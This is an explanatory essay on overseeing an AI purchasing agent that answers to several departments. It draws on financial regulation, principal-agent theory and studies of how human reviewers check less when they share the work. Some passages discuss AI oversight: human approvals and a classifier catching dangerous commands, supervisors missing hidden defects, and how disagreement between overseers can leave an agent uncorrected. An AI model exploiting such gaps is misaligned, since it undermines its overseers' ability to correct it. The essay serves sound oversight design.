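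On paper, the whole AIG group had a supervisor in its home country, as European rules required for foreign companies like it. The OTS had worked to persuade the European Union that it could fill this role and had promised continuous reviews of AIG and its subsidiaries. Yet one of its regional directors told the Commission that the agency's authority was meant to protect the savings bank, not to focus on the effect that a unit like Financial Products might have on AIG. John Reich, a former head of the agency, said he had never been sure what authority it had over Financial Products, which he thought had slipped through a regulatory gap.

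The OTS did conduct a limited review of the swaps, and a week before the investment bank Goldman Sachs first demanded collateral from AIG, it judged the risk too small to measure. It postponed a fuller review, citing a lack of time and staff. In a March 2008 letter, it warned AIG that the company's oversight of Financial Products lacked independence and transparency, as Claims Journal's *AIG Had Early Warning from Government Regulators on Risk, Says House Chairman* (2008) reports. But it began an in-depth review only ten days before AIG asked for a rescue, and finished it more than a month after AIG failed.

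Two of AIG's businesses also made each other's problems worse. Besides selling swaps, AIG lent out securities and invested the cash it received for them in mortgage-related assets, which lost value. State regulators had been working with the company to reduce that risk. Former New York insurance superintendent Eric Dinallo testified that the disputes over swap collateral made it harder to wind down the lending business and led its customers to demand their money faster. A regulator that watched only one of these businesses could easily have underestimated how much cash AIG would need for both.

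AIG already had a single overseer, the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), which weakens the case as evidence for naming one. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that the OTS lacked the ability to supervise such a large and complex company and didn't understand that it was responsible for all of it. The Commission mainly blamed AIG's own risk management and noted that senior managers were ignorant of the derivatives' terms and risks. It also rejected the view that regulators had lacked the power to protect the financial system. The states' authority over the swaps had a gap, but the OTS had the job of overseeing AIG and didn't do it.

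### One approver for the whole

A company could still require one person to approve the purchase as a whole after the departments have judged their parts. Adding this person, W, changes the authorisation table for placing the order from {F, O, L} to {F, O, L, W}. W doesn't need to do the departments' work, as a single overseer who replaced them would. She checks whether the agent can meet all the conditions together, whether the approvals rest on compatible assumptions, whether the order has effects that nobody has judged, and whether the facts have changed.

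If W can only reject, she can stop the impossible order for cooling units but can't get the warehouse its cooling. The company can give her role to a manager who has the authority to relax the departments' conditions, or have W find the problems and escalate them.

One objection is that W will become a bottleneck. If the agent places 100 orders a week and each takes half an hour to review, W has 50 hours of work. Reviewing only ten would take five hours, but the company then has to choose which ten. Sending her only the orders where the software has found a contradiction would miss the gaps, because the software doesn't know about those. It would be better to send her orders that involve several departments, can't be undone, or are of a kind the company hasn't bought before. Adding a few orders picked at random would show whether these criteria miss anything important.

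The more serious objection is that the review will become a formality. W sees three approvals, so she has little reason to expect a problem. The departments, in turn, may come to rely on her to catch what they miss. Reich compared the OTS to "a gnat on an elephant". The agency had a title and a promise to review everything, but it had too few staff and poorly understood the business it was supposed to judge.

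A company can make this less likely by requiring W, before she signs, to name the order's most serious effect that no department has approved or, if she finds none, to say where she looked. She also needs the full contract and the agent's log, not just the agent's summary. The company can test her review by planting a few orders with known gaps, such as a no-refund clause combined with advance payment, and counting how many she stops. If she stops hardly any, her review is delaying orders while providing very little protection.

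Who gets the job also matters. The head of Operations knows the purchase best, but she ordered the cooling units, and her warehouse will be hot if they don't arrive.

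## Overseers with different interests or beliefs

The head of Operations might approve payment in advance because she badly wants the cooling units, or because she expects the supplier to deliver. Finance might refuse because it has little use for the units, or because it doubts the supplier. The company can start to identify the reasons by asking both departments how likely the supplier is to deliver on time. If Operations answers 95% and Finance 70%, their beliefs differ, and looking at the supplier's past deliveries may bring their estimates closer. If both answer 90%, more evidence about the supplier won't help, because they disagree about how much a late delivery or a lost payment matters.

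### Several principals, one agent

Economists call it "common agency" when several principals separately try to influence one agent whose choices affect them all. *Common Agency* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1986) gives the example of a brand manager who answers to a marketing vice-president and a finance vice-president, each with some control over the manager's pay. In the paper's model, a principal is anyone who can reward the agent.

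The principals see the result of the agent's work but not the work itself. Each principal announces what it will pay for every possible result, without consulting the others. The agent adds up the offers and does whatever suits it best. Bernheim and Whinston look for an equilibrium, a set of offers that no principal wants to change while the others keep theirs.

They prove that in equilibrium the principals never overpay. Any principal can offset the others' offers and set the total itself, so a needlessly expensive total would not last. But the principals may pay for the wrong action. Separate offers work as well as cooperation only when cooperating principals could do as well as if they could watch the agent. Otherwise, acting separately generally adds to the loss from not being able to watch the agent.

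Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, models this extra loss for a government agency that runs a project for two legislative committees. The committees see what the project cost but not how much of the cost was unavoidable, so an agency with an easy project can pretend that it is hard and make less effort. To make pretending less attractive, the committees ask for less effort on hard projects. Each of them does this separately and ignores the harm to the other, so together they go too far. In a simple case, the agency's effort is

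effort = b − k × h

Here b is what the two committees together gain from one more unit of effort, and h is how far the project's unavoidable cost exceeds that of the easiest project. The number k is 0 if the committees know the unavoidable cost, 1 if they don't know it but act as one, and 2 if they don't know it and act separately. With b = 1 and h = 0.3, effort is 1, 0.7 and 0.4 respectively. (This version assumes that all costs in the range are equally likely and that the burden of effort is half its square.)

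An AI agent isn't paid a salary, so these results apply to it only loosely. They might matter more if several departments each scored the agent's work and its developers trained it on the total score.

### Checks that everyone leaves to someone else

Gailmard also describes a problem that doesn't depend on how the agent responds to rewards. Each committee can pay for an audit that may reveal the unavoidable cost, and the other committee learns the result for free. Suppose a thorough check of the purchasing agent's log costs $1,000 and would save Finance and Operations $600 each. The check is worth making because it saves $1,200 in total, but neither department gains enough to pay for it alone. The problem arises only when a check costs between $600 and $1,200, since one department would pay for a cheaper check and a more expensive one wouldn't be worth making.

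The two overseers in this example want the same thing from the agent. Gailmard shows that having more than one overseer is enough to cause too little checking, though conflict between them can make it worse. People may also check less for psychological reasons when others share the task, but each department here decides how much to check by working out what it stands to gain.

Better tools don't necessarily help. Suppose the truth is worth $1,000 to each department, a check costs $200, and each check independently has a 70% chance of finding the truth. If Finance checks, a second check by Operations adds 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 percentage points, to the chance of success. That is worth $210 to Operations, so both departments check. If better software raises the success rate to 75%, a second check adds only 0.25 × 0.75, or 18.75 points. That is worth $187.50 to the department that makes it, so only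 one department checks.

| Success rate of a check | Departments that check | Chance of finding the truth | Joint gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 91% | $1,420 |
| 75% | 1 | 75% | $1,300 |

With the better software, a second check would still be worth $375 to the departments together, but neither has a reason to make it.

A department is more likely to check if it gains something the others don't share. In the first example, a department would check the log if doing so earned it credit worth more than $400 to it. Gailmard also suggests that overseers could trade favours for audit duties, or that a leader above them could enforce a fair division. In a company, a manager can assign the check to one department and charge its cost to every department that benefits.

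### One agency, many committees

Several committees of the US Congress often oversee the same government agency. The Department of Homeland Security answered to 108 committees and subcommittees, even though the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001 had recommended a single point of oversight. Adding committees could increase Congress's influence over an agency, because each can investigate alone and notice what the others miss. It could also reduce that influence, because Congress usually has to coordinate a response, while the president can act alone.

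Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014), in *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, tested this with a survey of federal executives and programme managers in 2007 and 2008. They approached 6,690 people, and 2,225 from 128 agencies and bureaus gave at least partial answers. They asked respondents how much influence the White House and congressional committees each had over the agency's policy decisions, and how many committees actively oversaw it. Subtracting the committees' influence score from the White House's gave a scale from −4, where Congress dominates, to +4, where the White House does.

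The White House had more relative influence where more committees were involved. Across agencies, each step up in the number of committees, for example from "1–2" to "3–4", was associated with a rise of 0.22 points, nearly a third of a standard deviation. Clinton and colleagues also compared people within the same agency, which removes differences between agencies such as their subject or fame. In that comparison, each step was associated with a rise of only 0.07 to 0.09 points, which suggests that differences between agencies may explain part of the larger figure.

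The study measures what officials perceived during one Congress, when Democrats controlled both chambers and a Republican was president. It can't show that adding a committee causes Congress to lose influence, though the researchers found little sign that committees had multiplied in response to growing White House involvement. They also couldn't establish why the pattern exists, because disagreement among committees and the difficulty of coordinating occurred together almost everywhere. In 25 of the 30 agencies for which they could compare political positions, at least one committee stood on each side of the agency's officials. When the researchers included both factors in one analysis, the number of committees still mattered and the spread of their views had no detectable effect, but they describe this evidence as weak.

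Congress also had trouble working out who was overseeing whom. In the early 1990s, a joint committee studying how Congress was organised surveyed agencies' legislative offices by telephone, examined who had testified at hearings, and reviewed which bills had gone to several committees. A company that can't say which departments oversee its agent has the same problem, and a single confident user may have more influence over the agent than all of those departments.

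### When disagreement gives the agent more room

Suppose the company lets an agent set the warehouse temperature, and Finance and Operations must both agree to change its choice. Finance wants 20°C to save electricity, and Operations wants 14°C to protect the stock. If the agent chooses 17°C, Finance would like it warmer and Operations would like it cooler, so they can't agree on a change. The same is true of any setting between 14°C and 20°C. If both departments wanted 16°C, they would correct any other choice. The further apart their preferred temperatures are, the more settings the agent can choose without being overruled.

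The original order of cooling units needed every overseer's consent in advance, so disagreement left the agent with nothing it could buy. Disagreement about the temperature instead leaves the agent's choice in place, because the overseers need each other's consent to correct it afterwards. A company that moves from approving actions in advance to reviewing them later can therefore turn a deadlock that stops the agent into one that stops overseers from correcting it. Letting either department suspend the agent's choice and return the warehouse to an agreed default temperature would prevent this.

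An agent can also use the overseer who agrees with it as protection from the others. The Monkey Cage's *The oversight of too much oversight* (2013) describes how, in the 1980s, Congress tried to end American aid to the Nicaraguan rebels known as the contras. President Reagan wanted the rebels kept alive, and officials in his administration devised a plan to keep funding them. Gibson (2017), in *Multiple Principals and the (Lack of) Intelligence Oversight*, argues that adding overseers for American intelligence agencies encourages each overseer to neglect its duties and lets the agencies seek out the friendliest one, so the agencies end up deciding policy.

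### Overseers who exaggerate

To serve everybody fairly, an agent has to learn what each person wants, and people may have reasons to mislead it. In an assistance game, a robot acts for a person whose values it doesn't know at first and has to learn from their behaviour. Both have the same goal, so the person has every reason to teach the robot well. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to a robot that serves several people. The robot tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, but each person cares only about their own.

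Suppose an agent asks three departments what to spend on cooling and takes the average. Finance wants to spend $150,000, Legal $180,000 and Operations $210,000, so honest answers give $180,000. If Finance knows the other answers, it can say $60,000 and bring the average down to $150,000. Operations can then say $390,000 and bring it up to $210,000. In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a common method of learning from demonstrations has this weakness. The method matches the average of what people demonstrate, so a person can shift the result by acting as if they liked something more than they do. A computer can quickly work out the best exaggeration, so the difficulty of the calculation doesn't prevent cheating.

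A cleverer rule than averaging would not remove the problem. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 that if a rule does not use chance, allows three or more outcomes and gives everybody a strategy that is best whatever the others do, then one person dictates the result. The theorem applies when people may have any preferences. In 1978 he extended it to rules that use chance. Such a rule can give everybody a best strategy only if it is a lottery over rules that each either allow only two outcomes or leave the choice to one person. Under any other rule, an overseer will sometimes do better by adjusting their answer to what the others say.

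The exception for two outcomes applies to approvals when the departments vote yes or no on one fixed order and each cares only about whether it goes ahead. No department can then gain by voting against its real view. Once they can attach conditions, there are many possible orders, and a department may demand more than it needs so that it has something to give up. Allowing only yes or no votes would remove that temptation, but it would give whoever writes the order, possibly the agent, much more control over the result.

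Fickinger and colleagues propose making dishonest answers costly. In what they call a collegial mechanism, people show what they want through work that has consequences for them, whatever the robot does later. Each person then maximises

β × (payoff from their own work) + (payoff from the robot's work)

where β is how much their own work matters to them compared with the robot's. Suppose each person makes one choice, and payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 10. Misleading the robot means choosing something worth at least one point less than the best option, which costs at least β. The most they can gain from the robot is ten points, so honesty always pays if β is above 10. A lower value also helps. With three voters and three options under plurality voting, a third of possible preferences give a voter some reason to adapt to the others when β is 0, but only a ninth do when β is 1.

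A company could apply this by making Operations pay for express delivery from its own budget whenever it calls an order urgent. An overseer gives up nothing by clicking "reject" or typing a condition, so an ordinary approval form has a β near zero. The safeguard also weakens as people delegate more, because their own work then matters less compared with the agent's.

Even when people honestly choose their favourite options, a robot may not learn which option is best for the group. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The middle option is best for the two together, with a total of 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others, but neither person would choose it. Fickinger and colleagues also propose a robot that has people take turns choosing and rewards each person for an option only the first time they choose it, which leads them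 to reveal their whole ranking. Rankings don't show how strongly people prefer one option to another, so the robot's final choice can still be much worse than the best one.

### Rules that never settle

Departments may also have separate agents whose actions affect each other. *Interacting Principal-Agent Games* (Roberson, 2026) revisits a 1982 example by the economist Roger Myerson in which no stable set of rules exists.

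There are two principals, each with one agent. An agent privately knows whether its situation calls for action A or action B, and both are equally likely. It reports the situation, and its principal's rule then selects A, B or a safe action C. A principal gets 6 from the right action, 5 from C and 0 from the wrong action. An agent gets 1 from the right action, nothing from C, and either 1 or 2 from the wrong action, depending on what the other principal does. The agent has no reason to lie when the wrong action gives it 1, but it prefers to lie when the wrong action gives it 2.

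Agent 1 gets 2 from the wrong action if principal 2 selects A or B. Agent 2 gets 2 from the wrong action if principal 1 selects C. The principals' best rules then go round in a circle:

1. Principal 2 always selects C, so agent 1 is willing to be honest and principal 1 follows its reports.
2. Principal 1 now selects A or B, so agent 2 is willing to be honest and principal 2 follows its reports too.
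3. Principal 2 now selects A or B, so agent 1 would lie and principal 1 switches to always selecting C.
4. Principal 1 now selects C, so agent 2 would lie and principal 2 goes back to always selecting C.

Myerson showed that rules that select actions partly at random don't produce an equilibrium either. Even a tiny chance of principal 2 selecting A or B makes agent 1 lie. Roberson proves that, under broad conditions, an equilibrium exists if the principals tolerate rules under which an agent could expect to gain some small amount by lying, however small that amount is. With a tolerance of 0.1 in Myerson's example, principal 1 can select the reported action half the time and C otherwise, while principal 2 selects the reported action 20% of the time. Roberson also describes a type of contest between teams in which an exact equilibrium exists.

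Each principal in this example has its own agent, so the example is more relevant to a company where Finance and Operations each write rules for their own agent than to one where three departments share an agent. Finance and Operations could keep revising their rules in response to each other without either making a mistake. A manager who sets both departments' rules together could stop the cycle.

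### Betting on who is right

When overseers have different beliefs, an arrangement can look good to all of them because each expects to be right. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour.

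If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour. A robot that gave their interests fixed weights could not carry out this policy, because it would divide the cake the same way whatever the colour.

Critch and Russell call a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, where each judges by their own beliefs. They prove that such a policy must use each principal's own beliefs to estimate what is good for that principal. It must also multiply each principal's weight by the probability that they had given to what the agent then observed. After rescaling so that the weights add up to 1, principal i's new weight is

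wᵢ × pᵢ / (w₁ × p₁ + w₂ × p₂)

Suppose Operations and Finance start with equal weights of 0.5. Operations gives an 80% chance to the supplier delivering within ten days, Finance gives it 20%, and the units arrive on time. Multiplying each weight by the department's forecast gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescale to 0.8 for Operations and 0.2 for Finance. A second success with the same forecasts would move the weights to about 0.94 and 0.06. If the two departments had made the same forecast, the weights would not have changed.

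The formula changes whose interests the agent serves, even though it looks like the usual way of updating beliefs on evidence. Suppose the agent next has to choose payment terms for an unrelated order. Paying in advance is worth 10 to Operations and nothing to Finance, while paying on delivery is worth 20 to Finance and nothing to Operations. With equal weights, the agent would pay on delivery, because 0.5 × 20 is more than 0.5 × 10. But because Finance was wrong about the earlier delivery, its weight is now 0.2 and Operations' is 0.8, so the agent pays in advance, because 0.8 × 10 is more than 0.2 × 20.

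### Should a wrong forecast cost a department its say?

Independent principals have good reason to accept this bet. Two companies that share an agent might each agree to it in advance, because refusing would leave both with a deal they consider worse. Critch and Russell hope that more attractive terms will persuade rivals, including countries, to share powerful AI systems instead of racing to build their own. They add that the principals must still be willing to honour the deal after one of them has lost the bet.

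*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, lists further difficulties. Pareto optimality is a weak requirement, since an agent can meet it while serving one principal and ignoring the other. The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Operations is confident because it has seen the supplier's delivery records, Finance should ask to see them before it bets. If weights depend on stated beliefs, principals may also have reasons to misstate their beliefs.

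The case is much weaker inside one company. Alice and Bob each expect 27 from their bet, but the bet produces a total of 30 whatever the colour of the cake, while splitting the cake produces 40. Someone who cared about both equally would split it. A company is in a similar position with its departments. It gains nothing from Operations winning a bet against Finance, and it may lose by neglecting whatever Finance was there to protect.

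Finance also has no right to gamble away its authority over payments, because it doesn't own that authority. The company granted it to protect the company's money, which needs as much protection after a wrong forecast as before. Legal may have duties under the law that no forecast can change.

Overseers who guard against rare events would be at particular risk of losing influence. Suppose Legal thinks each contract has a 5% chance of ending in a lawsuit, Operations thinks 1%, and they start with equal weights. After 20 contracts without a lawsuit, Legal's weight has fallen to about 0.30. Yet even if Legal's figure is right, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 contracts would lead to a lawsuit. A lawsuit would restore Legal's weight, but by then the agent might have signed the contract that Legal would have stopped.

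The company can still learn from each department's forecasts without changing who has authority. It could record the predictions and have the agent rely more on Operations for delivery dates if Operations keeps getting them right. Finance would still have the final say on payment terms, but would use the better forecast. If Finance's decisions about payments proved poor over many orders, management could replace the person making them or openly change the department's scope, rather than have the agent gradually give those decisions less weight.

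## Whether several reviewers check less carefully

A department that skips a check because it costs more than the department would gain is deliberately free-riding. People can also check less without making any such calculation. Psychologists call it social loafing when someone puts less effort into a task done in a team than into the same task done alone. In early experiments, people clapped more quietly and pulled less hard on a rope when others joined in. One possible cause is diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less answerable when others could also act. A company can deter a free-rider by changing who pays for the check, but that may have little effect on a reviewer who believes she is checking as carefully as ever.

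The idea of diffusion of responsibility comes from research on emergencies that began with the 1960s murder of Kitty Genovese, whose neighbours supposedly heard her cries and did nothing. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) let students overhear what sounded like another participant having an epileptic seizure. According to *Bystander apathy*, a page from a psychology textbook, 85% responded when they believed nobody else could hear, but only 31% did when they believed four others could.

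On those figures, a group of five could be almost as likely to produce a response as one person alone. If each listener responds with a probability of 31%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one responds is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. A company likewise needs to know whether three reviewers together catch more than a single reviewer would, even if each of them tries less hard.

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews research on groups, which has also found cases where people work harder alongside others. People may try to outdo each other when everyone can see who did what, and they may make up for a partner who performs badly. They are more likely to loaf when nobody can tell individual contributions apart, when their partner is good at the task, and when both people are doing the same thing.

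### Two people watching one machine

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 participants, nearly all students, run a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One of their three simultaneous jobs was to check an automatic controller by opening the raw readings behind each of its 144 diagnoses. Some participants did this alone, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same diagnoses and that only the pair's joint result would count.

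People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Each pair together covered an average of 125 different diagnoses. The increase over 112 could be due to chance, but the sample is too small to show that the second person added nothing. Two people who each worked as hard as a lone participant, and chose their diagnoses independently, would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore seems to have removed roughly half of what a second person could have added. The controller never made a mistake, so the experiment measured how much people checked, not how many errors they caught.

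The pairs started ahead of the lone participants but lost most of their lead during the session, because people working alone checked slightly more over time and people with partners checked slightly less.

In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek also measured how many of the controller's failures people found. People who shared the job and expected feedback only on the team's result each found 25% fewer than people working alone, and as pairs they did no better than one person. When pairs expected feedback on their individual performance, each member checked about as much as someone working alone, and the pairs found more failures.

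A drop of 25% doesn't have to wipe out the benefit of a second checker. Suppose one person alone finds a share p of the failures, while two people who loaf each find 0.75p, independently. The pair then finds

1 − (1 − 0.75p)²

which is more than p unless p is above 8/9. So sharing the job backfires if one person would already have caught about nine failures in ten, or if the two partners tend to miss the same ones.

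Larger groups are riskier. Cymek and colleagues describe a calculation by Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear security, in which each new person makes everyone about 15% less reliable. Crews of two or three still beat one person, but larger ones end up doing worse. To see how that can happen, take a lone reviewer who catches 90% of faulty orders and suppose that each additional reviewer lowers everybody's rate by 15 percentage points:

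| Reviewers | Each catches | At least one catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 93.8% |
| 3 | 60% | 93.6% |
| 4 | 45% | 90.8% |
| 5 | 30% | 83.2% |

The 15% is an assumption, and nobody knows the right figure for department heads. But if effort falls at roughly this rate, adding even a third reviewer is a waste of time.

### Checking one after another

Approvers in a company usually review an order one after another, and the second may see the first one's verdict.

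Cymek's 2024 experiments tested both arrangements. Participants searched 320 images for a letter E that appeared in only 32 of them, a task similar to searching mammograms for tumours. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone and about 40 worked as first or second inspectors.

In the first experiment, the second inspector didn't see what the first had marked, and neither put in less effort. People working alone found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected if two people of that ability worked independently. There was plenty of room for improvement, since a lone inspector missed more than half the targets.

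In the second experiment, second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partner. Cymek had scripted these marks to be correct for three quarters of the session and then stop, as if a good colleague had grown tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors 8.9 and people working alone 7.6. The difference between second inspectors and people working alone is small enough that it may be chance. After the marks stopped, pairs still found 67% of the targets, against 36% for people working alone. Showing second inspectors their partner's work shifted effort to the first inspector, who may have worked harder knowing that someone would see the result, but it did little harm to the pair's performance.

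The second inspectors may have known that they were making less effort. When asked whether they had worked as hard as they would have alone, they averaged 5.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.1 for first inspectors. The difference just missed statistical significance. Cymek interprets it as a sign of a conscious strategy, though earlier research had not settled whether loafing is conscious.

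Older experiments that Cymek reviews are less reassuring. Second readers spent less time on a document and missed more errors when a very reliable person had already proofread it, but not when the first reader was less reliable. In a simulated chemical plant, where people had other jobs at the same time, second inspectors who saw the first inspector's results checked much less, although pairs still caught more defects than individuals. The head of Finance also has other work when an approval request arrives, so the chemical plant is probably the closer comparison.

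### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before giving them to a patient. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a children's hospital, and compared the observations with the patients' records.

The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses double-checked only 36 of them (1%) independently. For 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning that one nurse shared information that could influence the other, such as the dose she had worked out. The remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none.

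Westbrook and colleagues found no clear link between double-checking and errors where the rules required a double-check. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data were consistent with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Where the rules didn't require one, nurses chose to double-check about a quarter of the doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. The nurses may have checked these more carefully because they had a reason to. But nurses who choose to double-check may be more careful in general, and an observational study can't separate the two explanations.

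The study provides almost no evidence about independent checks, because there were so few to observe. It does show how easily a rule requiring two people to check can result in one person checking and another agreeing. A later review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, also warns that a completed double-check record doesn't show that anyone checked independently.

Even when double-checking prevents errors, it may take too much time to be worthwhile. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. Westbrook and colleagues timed the checks at 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Together, these figures suggest about 124 hours of checking for each error avoided. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different hospitals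 and different ways of counting errors.

### Naming one reviewer

Engineers at Meta review each other's software changes. An engineer can ask one person or a whole team to review a change, and only one reviewer has to accept it. When a team is asked, each member can therefore wait for someone else to do the review.

Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, tested a simple remedy on about 12,500 authors. When an author in the test group had asked only a team for a review, the software randomly assigned it to one of the three best-qualified people. Changes then spent 11.6% less time in review. The reviewers didn't appear to rush, since the time they spent looking at each change didn't differ significantly. Their other reviews didn't slow down, although one engineer had worried that they would neglect them.

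This is the best evidence that naming a person works in a real company, because the trial was large and randomized and the participants were doing their ordinary jobs. But Rigby and colleagues measured speed and did not count the defects that reviewers caught, so the trial shows that a named person picks up the work sooner but doesn't show whether she does it more carefully.

### One person and an AI agent

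People can also check carelessly when they review alone. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software, has a manual mode in which it asks the user to approve individual actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent submits. This suggests that they read plans more closely than repeated requests to run commands, though plans may also deserve rejection more often.

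Anthropic then had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent in a test environment and replaced one approval request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. An automated check, a classifier that judges each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests. Anthropic's totals also show how the two kinds of check overlapped:

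| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the number caught only from 937 to 943, because the testers refused just 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default, and the testers weren't protecting their own projects. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogged about the figures, agrees that constant requests wear people out, but points to the 11% that the classifier let through. Each tester reviewed alone, so social loafing can't explain the 13.6%. Three such reviewers with independent errors would together catch only 36% of the dangerous commands, even without loafing.

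Effort alone may not be enough either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who each supervised an AI agent on programming tasks. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others. Three diligent reviewers who ran the same unhelpful test would all have missed the defect, another example of correlated errors.

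Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, come closer to the question of shared responsibility. They gave 96 physicians ten written cases and, after a first diagnosis, advice from an AI model. The physicians saw different statements about who was responsible for the result:

| Responsibility | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
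| No special statement | 59.2% |
| The physician alone | 59.6% |
| Shared equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% |
| Reminders when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% |

The fall under equal sharing could be chance, but those physicians' confidence clearly matched their accuracy less well. Telling physicians that they alone were responsible made no detectable difference. Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible anyone felt, so diffusion of responsibility is only one possible explanation. Each physician also shared the blame with a company rather than a colleague.

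Experiments in which several people jointly review one agent's work are hard to find. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes the wider field as mostly laboratory studies of artificial checking tasks, or conceptual work without experiments.

### Departments that check different things

Unlike the pairs in these experiments, Finance, Operations and Legal each do a different job. Only Finance checks the payment terms of the cooling-unit order, and its name is on the answer. This largely removes two conditions that encourage loafing, which are duplicated work and anonymous contributions. Each department should therefore check its own question more carefully than it would if all three had to read the whole order. This is an inference from what causes loafing. The checking experiments didn't test it, because both partners had the same question.

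The protection covers only matters that clearly belong to one department. Payment in advance concerns both Finance and Legal, so each can assume that the other has checked it. The supplier's remote access can go unchecked even if every department answers its own question carefully, because each can assume that the others are handling the rest. The more competent the other departments seem, the safer that assumption looks.

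Ending every form with "Do you see any other risks?" to close this gap brings back the conditions for loafing, because three people share one vague question and nobody will know who failed to answer it properly. One named person should answer it instead. The approver for the whole order is the obvious choice, but she sees the order last, so she is also the most at risk of loafing.

### Designs that help

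Feedback on individual work has the most direct support. In Cymek's 2018 experiments, merely expecting it restored both effort and the advantage of having a second checker. Putting a reviewer's name on a form is less effective, judging by the physicians whom Liu and Wu told that they alone were responsible. But real faults are rare, so a company may wait years to learn whether a reviewer catches them. Airports deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags, which gives screeners more targets to find. A company that plants faults to test its approvers can tell each of them what she caught and missed.

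The evidence for hiding earlier verdicts until a reviewer has recorded her own is more mixed. Hiding them prevented loafing in the experiments where seeing a partner's results had caused it, but in Cymek's letter search the pairs did about equally well either way. Cymek also cites a Dutch study of mammograms in which radiologists who couldn't see a colleague's reading found marginally more cancers but also raised slightly more false alarms. The measure is easy to build into software, though. The hospital relied on nurses to keep their checks independent, which they rarely did, whereas a program can keep Finance's answer hidden until Legal has given its own.

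The approver for the whole order needs to see the three other approvals, but she can read the order and write down her concerns before opening them. Anthropic's testers caught less as the number of requests grew, which is another reason to send her only a few orders.

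## Who answers for the result

Suppose the company buys the cooling units after all. Six months later, an intruder uses the supplier's remote access to enter the company's network, copies customer records and shuts down the warehouse, causing $2 million in damage. Finance, Operations and Legal all signed the order, and each can show that it judged its own question properly. The company now has to work out who must explain what happened, and to whom.

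Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a manager, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, from bad publicity to a fine or dismissal. Someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, can expose waste but usually has to leave it to parliament to act. Bovens argues that accountability requires possible consequences, because without them the actor is only supplying information, though some scholars think reporting and questioning are enough.

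To describe an arrangement fully, a company therefore has to state who answers, to whom, for what, and with what possible consequences. The head of Operations might answer to the chief executive for her choice of units, and lose her authority to order equipment if she can't justify it. That differs from several other things people mean when they ask who was responsible:

| Relation | Example after the intrusion |
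|---|---|
| Causing the result | A technician switched on the remote access during installation, as the manual instructed. |
| Deserving blame | A manager read about the access in the contract and told nobody. |
| Being legally liable | The company may have to compensate customers, even if it can't identify a careless employee. |
| Being accountable | The head of IT has to explain to the board how an outsider got in, even if she did nothing wrong. |

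Bovens also separates accountability from transparency and control. Publishing the agent's log makes its work transparent, but nobody is accountable until a particular forum examines the log and questions someone. An overseer who rejects an order beforehand exercises control. Accountability comes afterwards, although people who expect to explain themselves later may act more carefully now.

An AI agent can produce an explanation and answer questions, and the company can take away its permissions. But the agent can't compensate the customers, and a person decided to give it those permissions. If the company held only the agent accountable, nobody would have to justify that decision.

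### Answering to several forums at once

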